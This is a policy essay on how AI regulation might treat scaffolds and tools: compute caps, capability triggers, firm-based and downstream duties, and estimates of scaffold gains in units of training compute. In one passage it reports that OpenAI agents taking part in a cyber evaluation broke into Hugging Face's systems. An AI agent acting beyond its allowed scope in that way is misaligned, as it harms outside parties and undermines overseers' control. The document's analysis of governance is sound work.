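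The combined score works less well than a cap here because it falls when a system uses fewer tokens, even if the system has become more capable. With b at 0.7, halving the tokens lowers the score by about 0.2. If running compute fell a hundredfold, as costs did in Gundlach and colleagues' strongest cases, the score would drop by 1.4, as though the model had been trained with 25 times less compute.

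Limits on running compute remain useful against harms that grow with volume, such as fraudulent messages sent to millions of people, because each message uses some compute. They are much weaker against harms that take only one success. By Ord's exchange rate, cutting running compute tenfold weakens a system only as much as cutting training compute fivefold. A strict cap also gives developers a reason to build scaffolds that waste fewer tokens, which makes the cap less restrictive. The regulator could keep lowering the cap, but would first have to test the system in its new scaffold to learn how far to lower it.

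## The case for triggers based on measured capability

If a regulator has to test a system to learn what a compute limit allows it to do, the legal duties could depend on the test result rather than on compute. A capability trigger does this by imposing duties once a system can do a specified dangerous thing, or once its developer can no longer show that it can't. A system that can break into a defended network sets off the trigger whether the skill came from a large training run, a better scaffold or a newly connected tool.

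### Hooker's argument

Much of the case rests on doubts about compute as a measure of risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to track. At the time, Sara Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, which builds language models and so has a stake in how governments regulate them.

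Hooker pointed to small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose in two years from an average of 38.59 per cent to 77.15 per cent. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily beat the older, 176-billion-weight BLOOM. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hooker compared models by their number of weights, while the thresholds are set in operations. By the European Commission's formula, an 8-billion-weight model trained on 22 times as much text takes as much compute as a 176-billion-weight one. Comparing models from different years also shows only that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Compute could still rank models from the same year fairly well.

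Hooker's point that the compute count leaves out retrieval, tools and longer inputs is harder to answer. A user could put sensitive biological data into the input of a model that was not trained on it. Hooker also noted that many products chain several modest models together, and that no law specified whether to add up their training compute.

Her other main objection is that nobody can say how much compute it takes for a given danger to appear. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 2023 US executive order's lower threshold for biological models sixfold without appearing to pose a new kind of risk.

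Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised relevant challenges but misjudged the role of thresholds, which they would use only as a filter. Their reply doesn't cover California's and New York's laws, which use the threshold as a bound and so depend on the prediction that Hooker says nobody can make.

Hooker proposed a trigger that depends only partly on measured capability. Auditors would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as specialised tests for biological risk. This keeps the auditors' workload predictable, but out of 200 models they would examine 10 to 20 whether none of the 200 was dangerous or 40 were. The ranking also requires test scores for all 200 before anyone knows which ones deserve a close look.

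### The safety buffer

Scaffolds also complicate capability tests, because they can improve after the test. Like Heim and Koessler, Davidson and colleagues want testers to use the best enhancements available. They would treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, based on ability instead of compute, so that protections such as restricted access start below the level judged dangerous. A developer can create the buffer by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass. In 2023 Anthropic lowered the success rate, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts. A model reached the threshold when it passed half the tasks.

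Suppose a test consists of 20 tasks taken from network attacks, and experts consider a system dangerous if it completes at least 10 of them reliably. A new model completes six reliably and another five about one time in ten. It scores six by the experts' standard, too few to count as dangerous. If a 10 per cent success rate is enough to pass a task, it scores 11, so the protections start at release. A year later, a better scaffold makes the model reliable on those five tasks. The system is now dangerous by the experts' standard, and the protections are already in place.

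The low pass mark also accounts for repeated attempts. If a system succeeds at a task one time in ten, a user who can recognise success and tries 22 times will complete it about 90 per cent of the time.

But this buffer only catches abilities that show up at least occasionally in testing. Suppose another model completes four tasks reliably and three occasionally, and always fails the other 13, six of them because the testers did not give it a program for analysing network traffic. It scores seven, so the protections do not start. When someone connects the program, the model completes 10 tasks reliably and crosses the danger line with no warning.

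The right size for a buffer is also unknown. Davidson and colleagues list the total improvement available from combined enhancements as an open research question, and without an upper limit on that total, no buffer is certain to be large enough. They think a developer that monitors how customers use its model could use a smaller buffer, because it could block risky enhancements as they appeared. A developer can't do this once it has published the model's weights.

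### Replacing compute thresholds or adding to them

Capability triggers could replace compute thresholds, or they could determine what happens to the models that a compute threshold selects. Few writers defend replacement. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer built on Hooker's essay, asks policymakers to consider "alternative or complementary approaches", which leaves both options open. Ansari describes Watson's proposal for a weighted framework that would count other sources of capability alongside compute, but weighing those sources is different from testing for the capability itself. Replacement is most common in the voluntary frameworks of AI companies, which tie safeguards to what a model can do.

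The supplementary version has more defenders, including Heim and Koessler. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes thresholds in much the same way. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that companies should watch for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models and regulators should use compute to identify those models. Ansari calls compute thresholds necessary but insufficient.

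EU law is closer to a capability trigger than its compute threshold might suggest. Article 51 of the AI Act lets regulators classify a model by its "high-impact capabilities", using indicators and benchmarks, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

The choice between the versions matters most for models trained with little compute. A pure capability trigger covers them in principle, but someone still has to decide which of thousands of small models to test, and with which scaffolds.

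### How existing triggers are written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two levels. OpenAI defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

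- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's assessments include tools and scaffolds. Its framework calls for tests with the best scaffolds currently available, and it covers new models, major new agents and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. A scaffold that a customer writes does not by itself prompt a new test. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the tests in detail, so an outsider cannot tell which score would count as reaching a capability threshold.

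Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could help better-resourced, expert-backed teams create novel weapons that could do far more damage than the COVID-19 pandemic. Both thresholds concern how much a system helps a person, so the tools that come with the system matter. The 2024 version directed testers to account for scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It also required a new full assessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work, even if the underlying model was the same. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now plans to publish risk reports every three to six months.

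The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, most of which the compute threshold selects, so its capability trigger supplements that threshold. Each developer defines its own risk tiers in terms of capability, with a safety margin for improvements after the assessment. Testers must match the scaffolds and tools the developer plans to use and the resources realistic attackers would have. The code has the clearest rules on retesting. Developers run lighter tests at points they set in advance, which can depend on training compute, running compute or access to new tools. They must also update their safety report if new tools or more running compute materially undermine its conclusions.

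### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's newest flagship model is the first the company has placed at its Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it.

The evidence came from automated tests and expert-led work. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led work,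 it built an attack that escaped from a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

Astra used far fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on the V8 test. A cap on the compute used to run models would therefore have allowed Astra, the more dangerous model, more attempts, whereas a capability trigger detected the improvement.

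OpenAI attached the designation to the model with "the right tools and access". Its published results for the benchmarks came from a configuration called Daybreak Blue, which gives security specialists fuller use of the model's cyber skills than the default product does. The trigger therefore measured what the weights could do in a more permissive system than most customers received.

The designation led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and initially limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, but that followed a separate incident, described below. The company published no score that separates High from Critical. It weighed the evidence as a whole and judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient for release. On 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI first applied the Critical level, *OpenAI is rewriting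 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The 2025 version did not specify in detail how the company would respond to Critical capability.

After releasing Astra, OpenAI also used it to run a new kind of system, always-on agents called "dots". On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about them to Astra's system card, the model's published safety report. OpenAI described dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities. A long-running agent can attempt things that aren't possible in a short session, so any trigger that covers scaffolds has to specify whether such a product needs a fresh assessment.

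### The objection that tests come too late

A developer can measure a capability only once there is a model to test. This is one reason Heim and Koessler prefer compute as a first filter, although they accept that capability tests track risk better. By the time a capability trigger applies, the weights already exist and someone could steal them. Testing itself can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

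Supporters can reply that a developer need not wait for a final result. It can test partly trained versions, use the previous model's scores to anticipate the next one's, and start protections when it can no longer rule out a danger. OpenAI took that last step with Astra 25 days before the designation, when it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter controls.

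This reply shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's warning in August came from tests on a model that already had the abilities it warned about. OpenAI was also expecting trouble and could pay for expert testers. A small firm that builds a new scaffold around someone else's open-weight model may have no reason to test for such abilities. Below the compute threshold, regulators get no early notice, and a capability trigger works only if someone thinks to run the right test, in a good enough scaffold, and gets an accurate result.

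## The case for regulating firms and deployers

Often one company trains a model and another builds the scaffold around it. OpenAI does both when it sells Codex, but a security consultancy might rent a model it didn't train and connect it to its own network-scanning tools. The model's developer may never have tested the model with those tools, and the consultancy's product could be more dangerous than one would expect from the model's training compute or published test scores. Some writers therefore want the law to impose duties on firms based on their size or what they do with a model.

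### Rules that follow the firm

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would apply to the firm's activities as a whole, including the systems it builds around its models.

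Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing, because AI products change quickly and their safety depends on what the firm keeps doing. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. A failure inside a bank, however, can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

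Rules for individual models can also miss dangers that arise when a firm combines models. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous, non-public knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the two could pose a serious risk together even if neither does alone. A scaffold that lets the agent query the weaker model would be enough to combine them.

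Regulating the firm also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model, which is the difficulty OpenAI's dots pose for a capability trigger. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer would regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models or systems. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whatever it called the result. Someone would still have to judge which gains are substantial, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities remain difficult to measure.

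Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to triggers that apply only once a dangerous capability appears, because these give developers a reason not to look for one. A firm above the spending line would have the same basic duties whatever its tests showed. They take no position on how strict those duties should be, but describe options ranging from publishing information about risky activities to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

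Their sample wording, however, counts spending on activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models, so it might not cover a company that spent $2 billion a year building scaffolds for other firms' models. As drafted, it covers scaffolds mainly when a large model developer builds them. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and a legislature could add spending on agents and other systems.

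### Revenue tests in state law

California's 2025 AI law bases its requirements on both a firm's revenue and the compute used to train its models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public collection of AI laws, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the state's compute threshold. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

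Illinois uses the same revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a risk plan start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

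In both states, revenue determines only which developers of very large models have the heavier duties. A software company with $10 billion in revenue that builds agents on rented models is not a frontier developer. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model above the threshold and have only the lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. It would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test if it spent more than $1 billion on research in a year. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which firms can afford to comply, but research spending better identifies those trying to build the most capable systems.

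Even for large developers, it is unclear how the law treats scaffolds. California requires a new risk report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and leaves the developer to explain how it decides what qualifies. A developer could reasonably conclude that adding a new scaffold does not qualify. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law applies to perhaps a dozen companies, and notes that startups, deployers and downstream users are exempt.

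### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds another company's model into its own product may be the provider of an AI system, and must then follow the Act's rules for systems. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk falls on the provider of the model, so a company that changes a model takes on that duty only if the change makes it the model's provider.

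Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and meet the duties for providers of such models. For other models, the documentation duties cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the standard at present.

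Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP to meet the compute test. One customer fine-tunes the model on an enormous archive of legal documents, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This modification meets the test, so the customer would normally become the provider of the modified model, even if the model is no better at anything dangerous.

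Another customer builds a scaffold that lets the model break into networks it could not enter before. Tuning it takes 100 rounds of trials at 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP each, or 1.6 × 10^23 in total, about a sixtieth of the amount needed. Because the trials do not update the weights, probably none of this compute counts.

The general standard applies to modifications of a model, which the Commission says typically involve training on additional data. It therefore probably does not cover the second customer, even though the scaffold greatly changes what the system can do. The Commission makes those who heavily modify a model responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk. That reasoning applies equally to the network-breaking scaffold.

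The guidelines make a firm responsible for a model it has done no training on in only one situation. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. The European Commission says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

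### Direct duties on downstream developers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another party's general-purpose model, whether by changing its weights or the software around it, so scaffolding counts as a modification. Ideally, they would regulate such developers directly only if the modification has raised, or is sufficiently likely to have raised, the risk to an unacceptable level, and if direct duties would meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what duties on the original developer can achieve.

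Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer, which generally has more resources. The developer could screen customers, monitor how they use the model and cut off those who break its rules. It could also allow for likely modifications in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. But Williams and colleagues accept that no developer can predict every modification, and that strict duties might lead developers to forbid harmless ones.

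They therefore sketch criteria for when direct duties should apply. The original model must already be regulated. The downstream developer must also have knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards, or have some other reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. Reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The downstream developer would then have to register with a regulator and show that the risk is acceptable or that its precautions are adequate.

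The customer with the network-breaking scaffold would probably have duties under this approach, because its system is much better at a dangerous task. It might satisfy the regulator by limiting the tool to networks whose owners had agreed to a test. The customer that fine-tuned on legal documents might also have to register because of the compute it used, but it could meet its remaining duty by showing that the original safety case still held.

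This approach fits the danger better than the EU's compute test, but it depends on what a downstream developer has reason to believe. A firm that never tests what its scaffold can do will have fewer reasons for concern, which gives it an incentive not to test. The approach also excludes modifications to unregulated models. Williams and colleagues chose that limit to avoid expanding regulation, though they acknowledge that significant enhancement could make a less advanced model unacceptably risky.

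A broader alternative is to place duties on everyone who uses AI for certain purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill that would have required many companies to write impact assessments when AI materially affected a person's access to jobs, loans or other services. They argue that it could have covered an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. They also doubt that users can detect dangers that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive. That objection is weaker for scaffolds, since a firm that connects a model to new tools knows which tools it has added.

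### Small builders and open-weight models

Small firms and individuals can also write scaffolds, since a working agent loop takes about 100 lines of code, and no spending or revenue test would cover them. Regulating all downstream developers directly would mean overseeing a huge number of firms and individuals. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules, and regulators would struggle to check every developer.

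Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulators have little technical expertise and should concentrate it on the few firms where new kinds of risk are likely to appear first. Disclosures from those firms would also help governments learn about a danger, but governments would have time to prepare only if smaller builders took a while to catch up. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they admit they have no very good answer. Another set of firm-based rules might work if only a manageable number of companies had the capability. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

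California's legislature made a similar concession in its 2025 law, which says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of downstream developers causing harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was responsible. They suggest that regulators investigate harms involving AI models before placing duties on downstream developers. This is sensible for frequent, limited harms, but for a rare catastrophe it could mean imposing those duties only after the first one.

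Regulation through the original developer works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor or cut off people who have downloaded the weights. A regulator could still require strong tests and a safety buffer before release, but the developer could not make up for a buffer that turned out too small.

Cloud companies could control who rents computers to run these models. Ansari discusses proposals that would have them identify customers and keep records, but notes that running models involves far more numerous and varied requests than training them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine would avoid these checks.

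Tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness, applies to individuals as well as large companies. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments clarify how it applies to downstream developers. A victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, which is difficult without knowing how the system worked. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to stop someone who builds a scaffold to carry out an attack.

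## Estimates of scaffold gains in units of training compute

How much a compute threshold misses depends on how far people can improve a finished model without another large training run. This is hard to judge from test scores alone, because a ten-point gain on an arithmetic test and a ten-point gain on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted the gains from many techniques into training compute, the unit that the legal thresholds use. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to score as well without the technique.

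### How the calculation works

The calculation has four steps, shown here with invented numbers.

1. Test a plain model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40 per cent.
2. Test the same model with the improvement. In a better scaffold, it scores 47 per cent.
3. Estimate how much training compute a plain model would need to score 47 per cent. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, it would need 10^24 × 10^0.7, or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.
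4. Divide this by the original training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 5.

The estimate depends heavily on how quickly plain models improve with more training. If each tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the same 7-point improvement would be equivalent to about 25 times as much training compute. A large estimated gain can therefore mean that the scaffold is very good, or that extra training does little on that test.

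Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small improved model beat a larger plain one. If the larger model used 20 times as much training compute as the small one and still lost, a plain model would need more than 20 times as much to match the improved one. How much more is unknown unless someone has also tested a plain model large enough to catch up, so most of the figures are lower bounds.

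Where the improved model came close to the larger one without beating it, Davidson and colleagues used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a rough estimate. Where a paper covered at least three sizes of plain model, they could fit a curve and estimate the gain from it. This worked poorly for Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on scientific papers. When Minerva also took a majority vote over many answers, the curve gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times the training compute on a set of hard mathematics problems. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the curve had the wrong shape.

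### A worked case: Toolformer

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught GPT-J, a small language model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. The researchers had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results helped it predict the words that came next. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with those calls included.

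Davidson and colleagues put GPT-J's original training at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, which comes to about 262 million tokens and 10^19 FLOP. That is a little under 0.1 per cent of the original training. GPT-3, the larger model in the comparison, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 times as much as GPT-J. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

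| Test | Plain GPT-J | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates, so its gain on those tests is more than 20. On trivia it lost to GPT-3 but beat OPT, a model with about seven times its training compute, so Davidson and colleagues record a gain of more than 7 for question answering. They found no significant gain on questions that needed translation. The gain for the same fine-tuned model therefore ranges from 1 to more than 20, depending on the test.

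The figure for dates is the least informative of these. GPT-3 did worse than plain GPT-J despite using 20 times the training compute, and no amount of training could give a model today's date. A calendar can, but the ratio of training compute doesn't measure how useful that is.

On the tests of missing facts, Toolformer sent 98.1 per cent of the questions to its question-answering system, which is itself a language model. The calculation leaves out the compute used to train and run that second model. It also leaves out the compute used to find useful tool calls. Schick and colleagues had to process more than a million documents to get a few thousand useful calls to the calculator. A developer would probably have to count this processing as generating synthetic data under the European Commission's guidelines.

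Even "more than 20" may not be a true lower bound. That would require comparing models of the same family that use their training compute efficiently. GPT-J and GPT-3 differ in design and training data, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 was also trained on too little text for its size. By a rule of thumb they use elsewhere, the best training run of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP would cover about 1.1 trillion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. A better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, which would lower the estimated gain.

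### What five techniques gained and cost

For each technique, Davidson and colleagues estimated the one-time compute for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. They also estimated the compute needed to run the technique, as a multiple of what the plain model uses on the same task.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost | Where it is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
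| Tool use (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | 1×, leaving out the tools | Training and running |
| Retrieval | More than 43 on one test of predicting text, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× | Training and running |
| Step-by-step prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10× | Training only |
| LATS agent | More than 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80× | Training only |
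| Choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200× | Training only |

The LATS agent is the only complete agent scaffold in the table. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes how it explores many possible ways through a task. At each point, the scaffold prompts the model for several next steps and tries them out, for instance by running the code. The model then scores the results, and the scaffold continues from a promising branch. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which the scaffold includes in later inputs. The scaffold can return to an earlier point just by sending the model the earlier text again. Davidson and colleagues calculate that LATS uses 80 times the plain model's running compute, based on five options at each of eight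 levels and two model calls per option.

GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This suggests that the scaffold's gain was equivalent to using about 10 times as much training compute, based on common outside estimates of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The exact figures are not public. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 times on a set of trivia questions, but they had only two points from which to draw the scaling line and call the estimate very uncertain.

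The figure for choosing among answers comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict whether a proposed solution was correct, and used its scores to choose among 100 candidates. With enough training problems, a 6-billion-weight model using this method slightly outperformed a 175-billion-weight model that gave a single answer. Results improved up to about 400 candidates, then got worse, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the scoring model rates highly. With few training problems, the method did not help.

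Even the highest running cost in the table would not deter an attacker with a few valuable targets. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a thousand-token answer from a model with a trillion weights would cost about 28 cents after a 200-fold increase. A service that answers a billion questions a day would then pay $280 million a day instead of $1.4 million. Techniques that cost little in training but a lot to run may therefore be missing from the ordinary product, even though a determined user could afford them.

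Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from step-by-step prompting when they looked at other models. Their first estimate used PaLM, a Google family whose largest model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier for a smaller model with prompting to match. A second estimate used models published in 2023 that were probably better trained, and it put the gain at 1.2 to 2 times the training compute on seven of eight tests. They could not calculate the gain on the eighth, a set of algebra problems, because the larger model did worse than the smaller one without prompting, although prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. Part of the drop may come from the tests, since most of the later ones involved less mathematics.

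Multiplying the gains in the table together would give a misleading estimate of their combined effect. The five lower bounds multiply to about two million, which would make an improved GPT-J equivalent to an unimproved model trained with 3 × 10^28 FLOP, 300 times California's threshold. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several techniques improve the same task, but found too few studies to estimate how fast the returns fall.

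### From below the EU threshold to above it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Someone then builds a scaffold with a gain of 5 on a programming test. On that test, the model performs like an unscaffolded model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. If the improvement needs fine-tuning at 0.1 per cent of the original compute, the total rises only to 8.008 × 10^24. With a gain of 5, any model trained with more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform on that test like one above the threshold.

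This doesn't make the two models equally capable. More training compute improves a model at most things, while many of these techniques improve it at only one. Toolformer did far better than GPT-3 at arithmetic but far worse at trivia. Breaking into a network takes several skills, including writing attack code, making sense of an unfamiliar system and keeping to a plan over many steps. A scaffold that helps only with writing short programs could leave the model too weak at the others. But if a dangerous task depends mostly on one skill, a large gain in that skill may be enough, even if the model is otherwise ordinary.

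Davidson and colleagues conclude that cheap enhancements can improve a model as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would, yet Heim and Koessler cite the same paper to support their claim that enhancements are unlikely to let models leapfrog others. Both can be right if the first claim is about particular tests and the second is about general ability.

Applying a published gain to a large model also assumes the gain is the same at every size. The model in the example took more than 500 times as much training compute as GPT-J, and Davidson and colleagues deliberately avoid extrapolating to larger models. Schick and colleagues found that tools, apart from the search engine, helped little in models with fewer than about 775 million weights. A much larger model may use tools better but need a calculator less, so any safety buffer based on gains in small models is also uncertain.

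### Whether anyone has repeated the estimate

The gains in the table come from models that appeared between 2020 and 2023 and from techniques that were new at the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nearly all the enhancements in the 2023 survey date from 2022 and 2023, which leaves little basis for a long-term trend. Developers have since built some of these techniques into training. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that models trained on coding-agent work now learn much of what scaffolds used to add, such as recovering from a failed step. If so, a scaffold from 2023 would add less to a current model than it did to GPT-3.5.

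Nobody appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for the agents of 2025 or 2026. Gundlach and colleagues come closest. They cite the 2023 gains, but their own analysis, which they call a first pass, compares the price and accuracy of the same models in different scaffolds without converting the differences into training compute. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) measures how much the choice of scaffold changes a single model's result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the compute-equivalent gain to vary with the amount of compute, but applies it to pre-training methods.

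The original method is hard to apply to agents because no amount of training compute would let a bare model do most of what they do, so comparing an agent with a bare model would make the gain infinite. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs on the same tasks. For example, a developer could take four models of one family, each trained with a different amount of compute, and run each in both a simple loop and an elaborate scaffold. The simple-loop results would show how much performance improves with training compute, and the distance between the two designs' performance curves would give the scaffold's gain for each model.

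Such an experiment would also answer an objection in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that current estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. Outsiders would struggle to run it on the most capable models, because they would need several models from one family and reliable training compute figures for each.

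## The same model tested in different scaffolds

Converting a scaffold's gain into training compute takes several models and a reliable scaling curve. It is easier to run one finished model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and compare the scores and costs. The results of such comparisons seem to conflict. In one, a better scaffold nearly tripled a model's score, while in others researchers could not distinguish the effect of a new scaffold from chance.

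### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing history

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that designed it, gives players no instructions, so they must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers.

ARC Prize runs every model in the same plain scaffold, without tools, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two features of the scaffold lowered the score. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it answers. The next input included past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the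 history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages, so in a long game the model lost the record of its early moves.

OpenAI rebuilt the scaffold with two settings from its own products. It kept the reasoning in the history from turn to turn and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer reinterpreted the game before each action. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

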